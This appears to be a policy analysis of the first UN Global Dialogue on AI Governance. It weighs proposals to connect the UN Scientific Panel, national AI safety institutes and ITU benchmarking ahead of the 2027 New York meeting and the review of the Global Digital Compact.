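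The consultations were more open than the meeting itself. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of non-government participant. Aneja and Gupta, from the Indian organisation Digital Futures Lab, welcome this but find it unclear how far the organisers will use the suggestions. Participants in a civil society meeting held just after the Dialogue also wanted more openness about how the organisers shape the agenda and use submissions, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

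Aneja and Gupta also think the Dialogue has no way to turn discussion into action. They want it to separate questions that still need discussion from harms that researchers have already documented, and to use those harms as the basis for setting expectations for companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits. The Dialogue cannot enforce anything under its present terms, and governments that took eight months to agree on those terms are unlikely to add enforcement soon. Their other main proposal, to create formal channels for evidence from affected communities to influence the Dialogue's priorities, is easier to adopt. The institutes lack such a channel too, so a published procedure for submitting evidence would help both.

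They wrongly count the absence of the United States among the meeting's defining features. Strickland spoke for the country in the plenary on the second day. They also describe the country as "peripheral", which is more accurate.

The organisers accepted much of the criticism without really answering it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the safety session that the Dialogue was not "a top-down platform" and was meant to help countries learn from each other. According to the Global Network Initiative, López and Tammsaar told the civil society meeting that the next tasks were institutional follow-through and deeper regional inclusion. Finlay promised that the work would continue between meetings rather than start from scratch each time.

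Unlike the IPCC's published answers to reviewers, none of these replies shows contributors what happened to their submissions. López and Tammsaar could have provided something simpler, such as a list of the main proposals they received with a sentence on why each did or did not reach the summary. The two ambassadors who chair the next Dialogue could still do this.

The ITU reported before the meeting that Tammsaar hoped Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", apparently referring to the conference that founded the UN in 1945. A summary of four broad areas is modest by comparison, but a larger result was unlikely from the first meeting of a forum with no power to make rules.

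### Proposals for a firmer link

Several people have proposed stronger links between the UN and the kind of testing the institutes do. The five questions about independence, from who sets the topic to who may publish disagreement, apply to each proposal.

Finlay made the most direct proposal when she opened the safety session. She asked the Dialogue to connect the UN Panel's work with other reports on AI safety and to "link to" the Network, but did not describe the link. As the Network now works, each government would choose the tests and the testers, pay for them, and decide whether to release the results. The White House has already used its power to decide on release. The Network handles disagreement better, as its list of open questions shows.

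A formal agreement would also need American consent, or something close to it, since the Network has no clear procedure for overruling a member. The United States, which voted against the Panel, is unlikely to agree. An informal link would be much easier to set up. The Panel is already allowed to consult outside experts, so it could send written questions to each institute and publish the answers. No government would have to approve this, although each could stop its own institute from replying.

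Finlay's idea was dropped by the end of the morning. None of the five points in her closing remarks mentioned the Network. Bogantes's closing list did include cross-border "regulatory sandboxes", arrangements that let companies test AI systems under regulators' supervision in several countries at once. Gill had proposed them in his opening presentation, but Latvia had also spoken in favour of sandboxes, so their inclusion may reflect what governments wanted as much as Gill's influence. Still, as a UN official who spoke at the start of the session, Gill had a better chance of being heard than an institute with no speaking slot.

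Lu suggested building on joint exercises. Countries would use a common method to collect evidence about AI systems in local use, and trusted organisations, apparently the institutes, would combine it without revealing companies' secrets. Each country would keep control of its own questions and testers. Each would also bear its own costs, which is the plan's main weakness, because countries without an institute would need money and training before they could take part. The institutes that combined the evidence would also have considerable power over what everyone else saw. Publishing each country's results separately would limit that power and let a country dispute the combined version.

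The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, shows that a similar arrangement can work on a large scale. Celeste Saulo, its head, told the session that countries had exchanged weather data for more than 150 years and that 193 now do so under common standards. Like the institutes, the national weather services are mostly government bodies. She argued that people trust their forecasts because anyone can check them against the weather that followed.

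AI testing has no such check for the most serious dangers. If an institute reports that a model could help someone make a pathogen, nobody wants to wait and see whether it was right. Institutes may also need a company's permission to test a model, while weather services don't need permission to measure rain. The comparison works better for ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives unsafe answers in Swahili, which testers in Kenya could check for themselves at any time.

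In January 2026, before the Panel had any members, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework", a common way to test the most advanced models. The Panel would help develop the framework, which would be an annex to a broader roadmap that the Dialogue could deliver. The Panel would bring more legitimacy than the Network has, because the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members.

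However, the plan fits the Panel's mandate badly, because the Panel may only assess existing research. If the Panel helped to write the test methods, it would later have to judge evidence from them, which would make its judgement less independent. Making the framework part of a roadmap is also risky, because governments would probably want to negotiate it. Negotiation among 193 governments seems unlikely to improve the Network's advice on technical matters such as how many test questions to hold back.

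The NYU plan could work if the institutes wrote the methods and the Panel only reviewed them. The Panel could point out, for instance, that a method had been tried only in English. That would count as assessing existing work, and governments would decide later whether to use the methods in their own rules.

A Chinese-led proposal starts from the UN instead of the institutes. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) calls for a UN-centred system of AI safety and governance based on broad consensus among countries. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng also works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does not belong to the Network.

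An advantage of this plan over the others is that China would be part of it from the start. It might also answer Pakistan's complaint about who sets the standards. But consensus lets any government delay or block a decision. That may be tolerable for general principles, but it would be a poor way to settle whether a particular model is dangerous, because China, the United States or any other country with a large AI industry could hold up a finding about its own companies.

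The report's authorship also raises the question of who chooses the experts. Its writing group came from the Beijing institute, other Chinese research bodies and the World Internet Conference itself. The longer list of contributors includes Chinese state media, academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil, and companies that make AI models (Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax). Company involvement is no reason to dismiss the work, since Western companies also comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. But an evaluation body with this membership would have as much trouble persuading the US government as the American centre has persuading the Chinese government.

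Zeng was also due to speak at the Dialogue, in the plenary for non-government speakers. The programme listed him under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not the Beijing institute. Of the speakers it named, he comes closest to representing an institute, and he is from outside the Network.

In March 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models. It is now turning the standard into its own testing system, which supporters describe as global public infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. ITU officials promoted the system in Geneva at the agency's AI for Good summit, held the same week as the Dialogue.

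The ITU can offer poorer countries a place in its standards work, which the Network does not do. However, companies can also join that work as paying members, so an ITU benchmark would need clear rules about who may influence the tests of each company's products. If the UN Panel compares the ITU's tests with the institutes' tests, the ITU staff in the Panel's secretariat should not take part.

A second official testing scheme could also give governments conflicting scores for the same model and no way to choose between them. The UN already struggles to coordinate its own work on AI. At the Dialogue, a UNESCO official reported that UN bodies were running 623 initiatives to build AI skills and capacity, only 87 of which involved more than one body.

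### What governments decide in 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026. South Korea belongs to the Network and hosted its July meeting, so Cha should find it easy to learn what the institutes do. But as co-chair, Cha has to be fair to countries that have no institute.

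The things Bogantes wanted in place before New York included shared terms, comparable categories of risk, compatible reports of AI incidents, and methods for testing models in many languages. She hoped that countries would eventually recognise each other's test results. The institutes could contribute most quickly on multilingual testing, because they have already run such tests together. Writing up the method so that a university in Costa Rica could repeat it would be a useful and fairly uncontroversial start.

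The founding resolution asks the co-chairs of the New York meeting to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Governments will negotiate this text, unlike the Geneva summary, and it will then feed into the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

This gives governments their first formal chance to bargain over wording that may draw on the Panel's findings. The Panel's report stays outside the negotiation, so anyone will be able to compare it with the negotiated text, as critics compared the IPCC's summary with its full report in 2014. But supporters of independent testing start at a disadvantage, because the negotiators are to take the Geneva summary into account and its areas of convergence do not mention testing. Supporters will have to argue for adding it, and opponents can keep it out just by objecting.

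If the Panel again stops accepting new figures a month or two before it publishes, institutes will probably have to publish their results by about March for them to be included in the report for the May meeting. Britain's Zero Energy test, published on 1 December, is well ahead of that deadline, but results that a ministry holds back for a political announcement in the spring may miss it.

The British government has so far used the AI Security Institute's November warning to press for a higher-level agreement among the G20, where about twenty large economies can act faster than the UN's 193 member states. A G20 agreement could still help the UN if it led governments to publish more test results. It would do less for the countries that came to Geneva because they were tired of hearing about such agreements only after they were made.

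The review of the Global Digital Compact later in 2027 will matter more to the Panel than anything in the common understandings. The General Assembly could then leave the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue alone, change them, or end them. A short amendment could let the Panel receive evidence from institutes under published rules, or require it to disclose whom it consults. Another could restore the body of governments that negotiators removed in 2025, which would give governments a regular way to pressure the scientists.

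Reopening the text is therefore risky for anyone who wants a formal place for the institutes. In 2025 the G77 asked for a stronger role for governments, and it may well ask again. Before the review begins, the Panel could adopt most of the useful changes in its own rules of procedure, including a public list of the experts it consults. Governments would then have less reason to impose their own version.

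A new Secretary-General will oversee all this, because António Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. Guterres publicly supported the Panel. His successor could move its secretariat out of the technology office, give it more staff or neglect it. If the Panel continues after the review, the successor will also propose its next members, who could include scientists from the institutes. Their terms should begin in early 2029.
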